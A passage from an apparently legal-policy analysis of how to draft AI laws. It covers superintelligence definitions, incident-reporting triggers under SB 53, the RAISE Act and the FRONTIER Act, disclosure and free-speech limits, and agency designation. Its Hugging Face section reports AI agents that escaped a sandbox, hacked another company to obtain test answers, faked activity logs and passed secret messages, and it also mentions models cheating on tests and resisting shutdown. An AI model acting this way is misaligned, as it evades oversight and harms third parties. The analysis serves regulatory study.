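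The bill's approach has some merit. A rule that ignored benefits might keep a model that finds new medicines off the market because of a tiny risk, and a fixed number could be badly wrong for a danger nobody has seen yet. Within 180 days, the Commerce Department would also have to set minimum requirements for assessments, and it could specify a scale in them.

Until it does, the phrase gives officials a lot of freedom. An official who disliked a verifier's answer could recalculate with $2 billion instead of $20 billion. A verifier can lose its own licence if models it approved turn out not to meet the standard and it gave no warning.

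### Superintelligence, the hardest term

The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar bans "superintelligence", a word that Gizmodo calls "nebulous". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in September President Trump ordered government documents to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which has made the word even vaguer. Under that usage, a law that banned superintelligence without defining it would cover ordinary AI such as spam filters.

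According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill introduced on 23 September defines superintelligence as either of two kinds of system. One exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the other can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Common Dreams quotes the sponsors' description of an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

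*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the planned bill that Sanders and Casar released three weeks earlier, used broader wording. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that could easily be modified to do so. They announced the plan on the day OpenAI released Astra, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. A prosecutor could have reasonably argued that the summary's wording covered Astra and several older models, because a system that equals people at law exams, coding and translation arguably does so across a broad range of tasks. Changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds" and "a broad range" to "most" removes much of that problem.

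The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, issued on the same day as the summary, drew the boundary differently again. It included systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban. A developer whose model resisted shutdown in a test would have faced prison under the press release, whereas the summary called for removing such abilities under an agency's supervision.

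Even the narrower definition does not specify which humans to compare the system with. Suppose testers divide cognitive work into 100 fields, and a model beats the average adult in 90 of them, the typical professional in 60 and the best living expert in 10. It exceeds human performance in "most domains" by the first two comparisons but not the third. The result also depends on how the testers divide the fields. If they split mathematics into 20 branches and treat child care as one field, a model that is good at mathematics is more likely to fall under the ban.

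The other half of the definition has a firmer meaning because it names a harm, but nobody can test for that harm directly. Officials would have to infer a model's ability to disempower humanity from smaller abilities, such as copying itself to outside computers, breaking into power stations or persuading soldiers to disobey. The September summary also mentioned "undermining" the US government, which might describe a model that writes effective political leaflets. The sponsors' later description uses "overthrowing" instead.

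These gaps matter more because the bill provides for up to 20 years in prison. A court would apply a stricter vagueness test than it would for a fine, and might well ask what Congress meant by "most". The bill's temporary pause, by contrast, applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and a developer can calculate how many it used. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, but the definition could reappear in another bill.

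Congress could make the ban usable by publishing a list of fields, naming a comparison group and setting the minimum share of fields in which a model must beat that group. It would then have to decide which capabilities it fears, because this test would ban a model that beats the typical professional in 51 harmless fields but allow one that beats every expert at computer intrusion and nothing else. The second model would be illegal only if it met the other half of the definition.

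### Why neither precise nor open words are enough

US drug law uses both an exact list and a broader similarity test. The list bans drugs by chemical name, so in the 1980s chemists sold slightly altered molecules that had similar effects but were not on it. In 1986, Congress extended the law to substances that have similar effects and a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of certain listed drugs. Sellers could no longer evade the law by slightly altering a molecule, but two chemists could disagree about whether a given molecule was similar enough. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a seller of "bath salts" argued that the law was too vague, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument partly because of the law's knowledge requirement.

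The trigger terms in an AI law could be too narrow or too vague. If the law named a single test of a model's ability to attack networks, a developer could train its model to fail that test and avoid the law. If the law covered models with "similar" abilities, an official could interpret that word broadly enough to reach a company whose owner had criticised the President.

Precision also depends on routine drafting work such as correct cross-references, so that courts do not have to work out which definition a clause means. The FRONTIER Act numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but other clauses refer to them by letter. Its definition of a frontier developer, for instance, refers to a "subsection (l)" that the section does not contain. A court would probably take this to mean the twelfth definition, since l is the twelfth letter.

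**Examples in the statute** narrow an open term but leave room for cases they don't list. The revoked executive order of 2023 covered models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* lists the order's three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Given these examples, an official would struggle to argue that an unrelated ability, such as writing good essays, makes a model a security risk.

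Examples help only if they have something in common. The law in *Johnson* listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, and judges still could not tell how much risk was enough, because some of the listed crimes are much more dangerous than others. The examples in the executive order are all dangerous abilities, so they make a better guide. A company could still argue that a new danger, such as mass manipulation, is too unlike them to count.

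Congress can put a general term in the law and leave the detail to an agency, which has more expertise and can revise a rule more easily than Congress can amend a law. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says the usual process of publishing a proposal, receiving comments and issuing a final rule takes several months to several years.

Congress has to grant this power expressly. The same paper describes a 2010 rule in which the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court upheld the rule because it found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, which was enough under the doctrine of the time. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so a judge would now decide which reading is better unless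 Congress had authorized the department to define the term.

The FRONTIER Act includes an instruction to define "substantial modification", a change to a model that requires a new report, but none to define "foreseeable" or "material". It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" itself, so a developer could argue that a rule counting only some kinds of benefit contradicts the statute. A clear instruction to define these terms would remove most of that argument. The instruction would also need some guidance on how to use the power, because the Constitution limits how much lawmaking Congress can delegate. The limit has been easy to satisfy so far. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for exceeding it only twice, both times in 1935, although some lawyers expect the Court to become stricter.

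A safe harbour describes conduct that is definitely lawful and leaves the rest of the law open. For example, the FCC allows broadcasters to air indecent programmes between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., so they don't have to work out exactly what counts as indecent during those hours. An AI law could protect any developer that passes a published test and keeps to a list of safeguards, even if a court later thought the risk unreasonable. Small companies that cannot afford a legal dispute would gain the most. However, the protection would also cover a developer whose model passed the test but did something alarming soon afterwards. It should therefore end when the developer learns of evidence that the test missed a dangerous ability.

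In an **advance ruling**, the authority tells a company how the law applies to what it plans to do. The US tax authority issues these as private letter rulings, and must generally honor a ruling for the taxpayer who asked if the facts were as described. A developer might ask whether giving its network attacker to 20 hospitals counts as deployment. *Hoffman Estates* accepted less precise laws for businesses because they can ask what a law means, and advance rulings give them a way to do so. But rulings take up expert staff time, and a ruling loses its value once the developer retrains the model. The authority would also need to publish its answers, with secrets removed, so that the best-connected companies aren't the only ones who know what the law means.

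Regulators can also define a term by keeping a list. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a chemical is "new" if it is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses a similar approach for AI, in which a model would stop being "frontier" once regulators understood its risks. A company could quickly check whether its model was listed. But it is hard to decide when regulators understand a model well enough to list it, and a listed model can still be dangerous.

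### One clause, rewritten

A first draft of a licensing law might forbid releasing "a model posing unreasonable risk" without a licence. The Toxic Substances Control Act used similar words for chemicals. In 1991 a court threw out most of the Environmental Protection Agency's ban on asbestos, largely because the agency had not properly weighed the costs of the ban against less burdensome options. In 2016 Congress kept the words "unreasonable risk" but changed their meaning by telling the agency to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable.

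The clause could instead **name the ability** it covers, such as "a model that can take over a company's computer network without human help". The developer of the network attacker would then know that the law applies to its model, and an official could not use the clause against a chatbot that gives rude answers. But the clause would cover fewer dangers. Biological weapons would need a separate clause, and a danger that nobody thought of would have none. The words "without human help" also leave out a model that is highly dangerous when a fairly skilled criminal uses it. A second test could pair the model with such a person.

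The word "can" in a trigger clause is open to dispute, because a model that succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts can do it in some sense. The clause could refer to a test specified by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so that the company and the centre can each run it and compare results. Developers would start training for the test, so the centre should publish the method and scoring but keep the networks used in the test secret and replace them regularly.

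The FRONTIER Act has a weak version of this idea. Before making the finding needed for an emergency order, the Secretary must apply any relevant methods the Secretary has published. This duty has no effect if the Secretary publishes no methods, so the redraft should set a deadline for publishing them.

**Setting a score.** Suppose a model meets the trigger if it succeeds in at least 20% of attempts. At a 20% success rate, it would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about two-thirds of the time. With a fixed threshold, everyone reaches the same answer and the centre's decisions are easy to check. But the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since 19% is hardly safer than 20%, and a developer could lower the score by testing the model with poor tools. The clause therefore has to specify the number of attempts and require a good set-up.

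**Adding a default for doubt.** With 100 attempts and a 95% interval, 11 successes or fewer rule out a true rate of 20%, and 29 or more establish a rate above it. Anything from 12 to 28 is inconclusive. The default tells the company what to do in the meantime, at the price of restricting some models that turn out to be below the mark. The finished clause might read:

> (a) No one may release a frontier model with network-attack capability without a licence.
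>
> (b) A model has network-attack capability if its true success rate on the Center's published network test, without human help, is at least 20%.
>
> (c) Before release, the developer must attempt the test at least 100 times, with the model's refusals switched off and using the most effective tools reasonably available.
>
> (d) If the 95% confidence interval for the success rate includes 20%, the developer may give the model only to users approved by the Center. This restriction ends after 60 days unless the Center finds, with written reasons, that the model has the capability.
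>
> (e) The Center may also designate a model that scores below 20%, if written evidence shows that it can cause comparable damage to real networks.

Suppose the network attacker succeeds in 24 of 100 attempts. The interval runs from about 16% to 34%, so paragraph (d) applies. The company can supply centre-approved hospitals that want to test their own defences, but cannot yet sell to everyone. At the same success rate, it would take more than 400 attempts for the whole interval to rise above 20%. The centre would need either the computing budget for those attempts or other evidence, such as an attack on a real system.

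Paragraph (e) deliberately brings back some of the vagueness that the rest of the clause removes. Without this paragraph, a developer could train its model to fail the test and then sell it freely. "Comparable damage" is open to argument, but a judge can look at what other models that pass the test do to real networks. The developer should also be able to ask for an advance ruling on the term, and should face no penalty for releases made before the centre designates the model.

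## Writing disclosure duties and their reporting triggers

A law that imposes a disclosure duty has to specify which events count, what the company must know before the deadline starts to run, and how long it then has to report. For decades, US securities law has defined which events count largely through one open-ended term, "material".

### What "material" means to an investor

Companies that sell shares to the public may not mislead investors about "material" facts. The Supreme Court defined the term in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about a document asking shareholders to approve the sale of a company's assets. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A lower court had asked only whether an investor *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low because companies fearing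 liability would give shareholders too much trivial information.

Many important facts concern events that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a manufacturer had publicly denied being in merger talks while they were under way. It argued that talks are not material until the companies agree on price and structure. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and told judges to weigh the probability of the event against its magnitude. Suppose a share trades at $20 and a merger would pay $40. A 10% chance of the merger adds about $2 to the share's value, which most investors would want to know, while a 0.1% chance adds only two cents.

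The investor's version of this calculation depends on the developer's size, so an AI law should not simply copy it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the network attacker escapes and causes $30 billion in damage, and that its developer would have to pay for all of it. The expected loss is $300 million. For a developer worth $20 billion, that is 1.5% of the company's value, and an investor might well care. For a developer worth $1 trillion, it is 0.03%, and an investor could reasonably ignore it, although the danger to hospitals is the same. A law that uses "material" should therefore specify who the fact must matter to, such as an official considering an emergency order.

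In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. The company argued that such reports could not be material unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this rule because doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence, and investors know this. By the same reasoning, a model's completion of a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts could be worth reporting, even though ten attempts are too few to show whether its true success rate is above a 50% threshold.

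The Court also noted in *Matrixx* that companies have no general duty to disclose every material fact. They must disclose a material fact when silence would make another statement misleading, or when a specific rule requires it. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, wrote such a rule for cyberattacks.

### A clock that starts with the company's own judgement

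The SEC's rule required a company to file a public report within four business days of judging a cyber incident to be material. The company had to make that judgement "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The US Attorney General could postpone publication if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

This design spares a company from publishing guesses on the first day, but it also lets the company influence when the clock starts, because it can put off the judgement. In the first months, though, several companies reported incidents they had not judged material. In January 2024, for example, a week after detecting the break-in, Microsoft reported that Russian state hackers had read some of its staff's email. It filed under the heading for material incidents but said the break-in had not materially affected its operations. In May 2024 Erik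 Gerding, who ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to use a different heading for incidents they had not judged material, since investors could no longer tell which ones were serious. Many companies then switched.

Public disclosure also gave attackers a way to put pressure on victims. In November 2023, before companies had to comply with the SEC's disclosure rule, a ransomware gang complained to the agency that one of its victims had failed to file a report. Banking groups later asked the SEC to withdraw the rule, partly because extortionists were exploiting it.

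An AI law can avoid some of this by having companies send the first report confidentially to a regulator. A company can then report before it has finished its investigation, without alarming investors or helping an attacker. The regulator still needs a way to separate suspected incidents from confirmed ones, or it will have the SEC's problem with headings.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

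California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and the proposed FRONTIER Act all require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The Californian text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four categories of incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies them almost word for word. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act also lists four, but drops the injury requirement from two.

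| | California | New York | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights | Only if it leads to death or injury | Only if it leads to death or injury | Always |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | Always |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | If it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Same | Same |
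| What starts the clock | "Discovering" the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | Learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Under the injury requirement, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the network-attacking model, the company would not have to report the theft to California until somebody was hurt. By then the thieves could have copied the weights many times, and a hospital would probably have already told the state about the injury.

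How a rule words the knowledge that starts the reporting clock matters as much as the number of hours it allows. Suppose an engineer sees on Monday that the model has logged in to an outside computer, and the company's safety committee concludes on Friday that this was a loss of control. A clock like the SEC's would start on Friday. The FRONTIER Act's clock depends on the facts the company has learned, so it would start on Monday if the engineer's evidence was good enough, whatever the committee thought. California's term "discovering" could mean either day.

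New York requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred *or* within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. A company that learned the facts on Monday but made its determination on Friday could argue that the 72 hours began on Friday. Legislators may not have intended to allow this choice, and adding "whichever is earlier" would remove it.

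New York also requires every frontier developer to report, but its main penalty clause covers only large developers, which face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, any frontier developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

### The Hugging Face breach under each law

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful case for testing these definitions because it was serious but hurt nobody physically. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software. They found an unknown flaw in that service, got out, and broke into Hugging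 Face to look for the answers to the hacking test.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face shut it down without OpenAI's help and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and said so publicly the next day.

**California.** The damage was far below $1 billion and nobody died or was injured, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, work through its elements and conclude that it is uncertain whether the category applies. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A later investigation by METR found that they had. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking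 a log looks very much like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring.

KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems closer to the text, because the exclusion covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not deception or an attack on a real company.

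The remaining element is whether the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy because the harm was so far from mass casualties. One could answer that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes an unsupervised cyberattack, and that hundreds of agents had just carried one out against a company unconnected to the test. But the developer would still have to connect the attack to a disaster of the required size.

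State officials decided that the law did not apply. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR published its findings on the faked logs about two weeks later, so the case for applying the deception category now looks stronger. If that category applied, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the report would have been due by 4 August.

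New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force in July. Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. If the law had applied, whether OpenAI had to report would have depended on the same argument about deception, but the deadline would have been 23 July.

The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would probably have given a clearer answer. Its definition required only demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, together with one of several kinds of event, such as a model acting autonomously in ways its user had not requested. The 2026 amendments replaced this with California's definition.

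The FRONTIER Act would very likely have required a report, because the bill counts loss of control even when no one is injured. The bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that it had not lost control because it could switch the agents off at any time. That argument seems weak, since the company did not know what its agents were doing and the victim had to stop them. Counting from 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July.

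The 72-hour reporting period could have started much earlier. Control arguably ended when the agents left the sandbox, before they reached Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. If its staff knew enough then to believe that agents had escaped, the 72 hours would have started in May. An investigator would need OpenAI's internal messages and logs to find out.

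A reporting duty matters most for incidents that a company has not chosen to announce. Mission Local describes one from May, in which autonomous agents took over a German website. The public learned of OpenAI's connection to it in September, from Reuters. OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July, by contrast, came before every deadline counted from 20 July, so a legal duty might have added nothing in that case.

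### Improving the incident trigger

Arnold and Llerena object that the deception category requires a company to know whether an incident shows increased risk, or whether an agent meant to deceive, before it has to report. This often becomes clear only after an investigation. They want laws to cover model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or security failures. They think the laws can cover more incidents because the existing reports are short.

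A reporting trigger can be too broad. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that S.B. 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. If every attempt required a report within 72 hours, officials would face the same excess of trivial information that worried the Supreme Court in *TSC*.

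OpenAI has proposed a narrower change. In August it asked California to extend S.B. 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would watch for models that might both get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach, but it might not cover the German website, because somebody can take over a website without seeing anything confidential. It also would not cover a model that escapes to the internet and is caught before it attacks anyone. Requiring only one of the two conditions would cover the website but not the escape.

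A more practical trigger might be a model reaching any outside computer, account or network that its developer had not authorised it to use. An engineer can usually establish this from logs without deciding what the model intended. The developer could send a brief notice within 72 hours and a full report a month later. Arnold and Llerena suggest similar two-step reporting for cases where an immediate report would interfere with containing the incident. Failed escapes could go into a quarterly summary. The trigger would miss sabotage entirely inside the company, so the rules would still need the deception category.

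California and the FRONTIER Act already provide for quarterly summaries on the dangers of internal use. California requires a large developer to send a summary of "any assessment" it makes, so a developer that makes no assessment could argue it has nothing to send. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, requires a summary of "an assessment", which implies that there must be one. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty tied to an assessment gives companies a reason to skip the assessment unless the law sets a minimum.

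Drafters also need to consider what a report must contain. California's form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. An official reading those answers about the Hugging Face incident would not know how strong the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, or how long OpenAI took to notice. New York could fill this gap without a new law, because the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows the state's AI office to consider additional reporting requirements, including information gathered after an incident.

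### Misleading statements and redactions

A company can comply with a reporting duty and still mislead readers. Suppose the network attacker succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, against a danger mark of 50%, and its developer announces that the model "did not reach the danger mark in testing". The statement is true, but most readers would conclude that the company had ruled the danger out.

California and New York ban frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The bans extend beyond official reports, so they could apply to a blog post or an interview. Neither law specifies who must consider a statement important for it to be material, so courts have no equivalent of the "reasonable investor" standard used in securities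 cases.

The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower. It covers only the public report on a new model, and only statements that the developer knows are inaccurate or give a false impression. A separate federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to an agency about something material. That law would cover confidential incident reports, but neither rule would cover a misleading interview.

All three texts protect a developer's statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that made 100 well-designed attempts to draw out its model's abilities and reported the result honestly would be protected even if somebody later found a better method. If a company stopped at ten attempts because it feared the result, it might still sincerely believe its model was harmless, but a court could find that belief unreasonable.

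The ban on misleading people about compliance is only as effective as the framework's wording is clear. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaching S.B. 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Developers have some reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to break and harder to misdescribe. Regulators could weaken this incentive by setting minimum standards for frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act would.

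California and New York also let developers redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The FRONTIER Act adds "risk-prevention mechanisms" to what a developer may protect. That could cover much of a safety framework, which mostly describes how the company prevents risks. But the developer would have to send the full version to the Commerce Department, so officials could check whether the redactions were fair.

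### Free-speech limits on compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits laws that require companies to publish information, because such laws compel speech. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer in Ohio had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose those costs. Under this test, a government may require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Several lower courts have also accepted public purposes other than preventing deception.

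In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost services from the state, including abortion. The Court held that the *Zauderer* test did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because its subject was highly controversial. The Court added that it was not questioning ordinary health and safety warnings.

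In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a California law that required social media companies to report to the state how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court found that this made companies take positions on contested political questions. It applied the strictest constitutional test and held that the reporting requirement probably failed it. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce those parts of the law.

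A requirement to report AI incidents is fairly easy to defend, because the date of a break-in and the number of computers an agent entered are facts about the company's own product. A requirement to publish an opinion on whether the model could cause a catastrophe is easier to challenge, since experts disagree about the answer and some consider the question political. S.B. 53 reduces the risk of a challenge by letting each developer choose its own thresholds and summarise its own assessments. A law that made every developer use an official scale of danger would make it easier for the public to compare disclosures, but it would look more like the law in *X Corp.* A drafter could require test results on a common scale and leave the conclusion to the regulator.

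xAI, the developer founded by Elon Musk, is testing these limits in a challenge to another Californian law, A.B. 2013. Since January 2026, that law has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they used for training, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI argues that the law compels speech, is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He was not persuaded that xAI had identified trade secrets the summary would expose, or that consumers could learn nothing useful from it.

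The ruling did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional, and it concerned facts about training data, so it offers less support for requiring developers to state opinions about risk. S.B. 53 is also less exposed to the trade-secret argument because it lets developers redact trade secrets, while A.B. 2013 has no such exception.

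## Deciding who applies the trigger and how far they may choose

Somebody has to apply even a precise trigger. The rewritten clause on network attacks gave that job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but lawmakers could also give it to the developer, an outside verifier or a judge.

### Four possible deciders

| Decider | What it can see | Rough time to a decision | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
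| Developer | Everything, including tests it never publishes | Hours or days | Clearing a dangerous model, because a delay costs it sales |
| Outside verifier | Whatever the developer gives it access to | Days to months | Clearing a dangerous model to keep a client |
| Agency | Reports, plus its own tests if it has the model | Days to months | Either kind, depending on what its leaders fear being blamed for |
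| Court | Evidence that the two sides present | Hours for a temporary order, often more than a year for a judgment | Trusting an expert it cannot check, or waiting for proof that comes too late |

The developer makes the first decision under nearly every regime, because it has the model and the test results before anyone else. Lawmakers mostly have to choose who can overrule that decision. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires a large developer's framework to cover how it identifies dangerous capabilities and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally.

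A verifier working inside the company can notice a problem early. Under the bill, a verifier that learns its earlier approval no longer holds must tell the government within seven days. An agency learns of the problem later but can compare several companies' models. A judge has no stake in the company's sales or the agency's reputation, but must wait for someone to bring a case and probably cannot tell a good capability test from a bad one.

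### How the EU decides

The EU divides the decision between the developer and the European Commission. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may include arguments that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects these arguments as too weak, the heavier duties continue to apply.

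The company whose model can break into networks would probably fail to rebut the presumption, because its own tests show that ability and it trained the model with ten times the threshold amount of compute. A developer whose huge training run produced a mediocre model would have a better case. The Act gives the Commission no deadline for its answer, and the presumption holds in the meantime, so any delay hurts the developer.

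The Commission can also designate a model whose developer failed to notify it. Its power to designate models below the threshold might cover the distilled model that can attack networks, but only if somebody outside the company found out how capable that model was.

A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. It can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, but must usually do so within two months of learning of it. Unless the court acts quickly, a mistaken designation could last for much of a model's commercial life.

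Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Designation and suspension are therefore separate decisions. A designated developer has to test its model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, but can keep selling the model. A wrong designation mostly wastes compliance work, so the Commission can reasonably designate on weaker evidence than it would need for a recall.

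### How MetLife escaped its designation

American financial law has a longer record of designating companies under an open standard. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council may place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress or activities "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". The Act lists ten factors for the Council to consider and lets it add any other "risk-related factors" it deems appropriate.

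The Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate a company as systemically important only by a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, and the company can first contest the proposal at a hearing. The Council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and, in December 2014, the insurer MetLife, which was the only one to sue.

In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled MetLife's designation in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. She found first that the Council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it. In that guidance, the Council had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it assumed MetLife's distress and considered what would follow. She also found that the Council had not properly supported its predictions of damage to other firms. She did not object that the statutory standard was too vague.

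Collyer's remaining reason was that the Council had ignored what the designation would cost MetLife. The Council thought the Act did not require it to consider cost, but Collyer decided that cost was one of the "risk-related factors", partly because a heavy regulatory bill could itself weaken the company. The same open wording that let the Council choose its reasons also let her add cost to them.

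The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in January 2018 under a new administration. By October 2018 the Council had released the other three companies as well. The standard had some effect, since GE Capital earned its release by selling most of its business and becoming much less of a threat. But the Council had not brought any of the four companies under lasting supervision.

An AI regulator could lose in the same way. Suppose the Commerce Department publishes guidance promising to estimate how likely criminals are to misuse a model. It then suspends the network attacker because of its test results, assuming that criminals will misuse it instead of estimating how likely that is. The developer would cite *MetLife* and would have a good argument. The department could avoid this by making the estimate or by never promising one. It could also publish no guidance, which would give a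 court less to hold it to but leave developers unsure how it would decide.

Collyer's ruling came 15 months after the designation. That delay may be tolerable for an insurer, whose business changes slowly. But an AI developer that won its case after 15 months would regain the right to sell a model that its rivals had probably overtaken.

### How much Congress can leave to an agency

*Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies on ambiguous laws, but it left agencies more freedom where Congress has deliberately given it to them. Congress can do this by telling an agency to define a term, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". The judge then decides how far the delegated power extends and whether the agency used it sensibly.

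*Loper Bright* concerned the meaning of laws, and judges still generally accept an agency's findings of fact if the evidence reasonably supports them. Suppose the Commerce Department finds that the network attacker succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts and calls this a "cyberattack". A judge would probably accept the success rate but decide independently whether an attack on a test network is a cyberattack.

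Congress also has to choose how much to delegate. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares two approaches. The 2023 executive order required the Commerce Department to choose the technical conditions for its reporting rules, while the final version of S.B. 1047 let a California agency change only the compute figures. The narrower power leaves companies less to dispute. But if compute stopped being a good indicator of danger, an agency with that power could not switch to another measure.

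In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress had not delegated too much power to the Federal Communications Commission. Congress had told the commission to collect enough money from telephone companies to support affordable services for groups such as rural customers and schools, but had set no rate or cap. The Court upheld the scheme because the law made the general policy and its limits clear enough. A power to suspend models that present an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines partly by numbers of deaths and dollar amounts, would probably pass the same test.

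The case also matters for outside verifiers. A private company helps the Commission calculate what to charge, and the challengers argued that this gave government power to a private body. The Court disagreed because the company only advises and the Commission decides. If a verifier's adverse report automatically stopped a release, a developer could argue that the verifier was exercising government power. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids that argument by having the verifier refer the danger to the Secretary of Commerce, who decides whether to act.

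### Permits for speech

Officials have much less freedom when they issue permits for speech. In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a civil rights minister who had led a march without a permit. The city's law let officials refuse permits on grounds as broad as "good order, morals or convenience". The Court required "narrow, objective, and definite standards", and held that a person may ignore a permit law that lacks them and speak without a permit.

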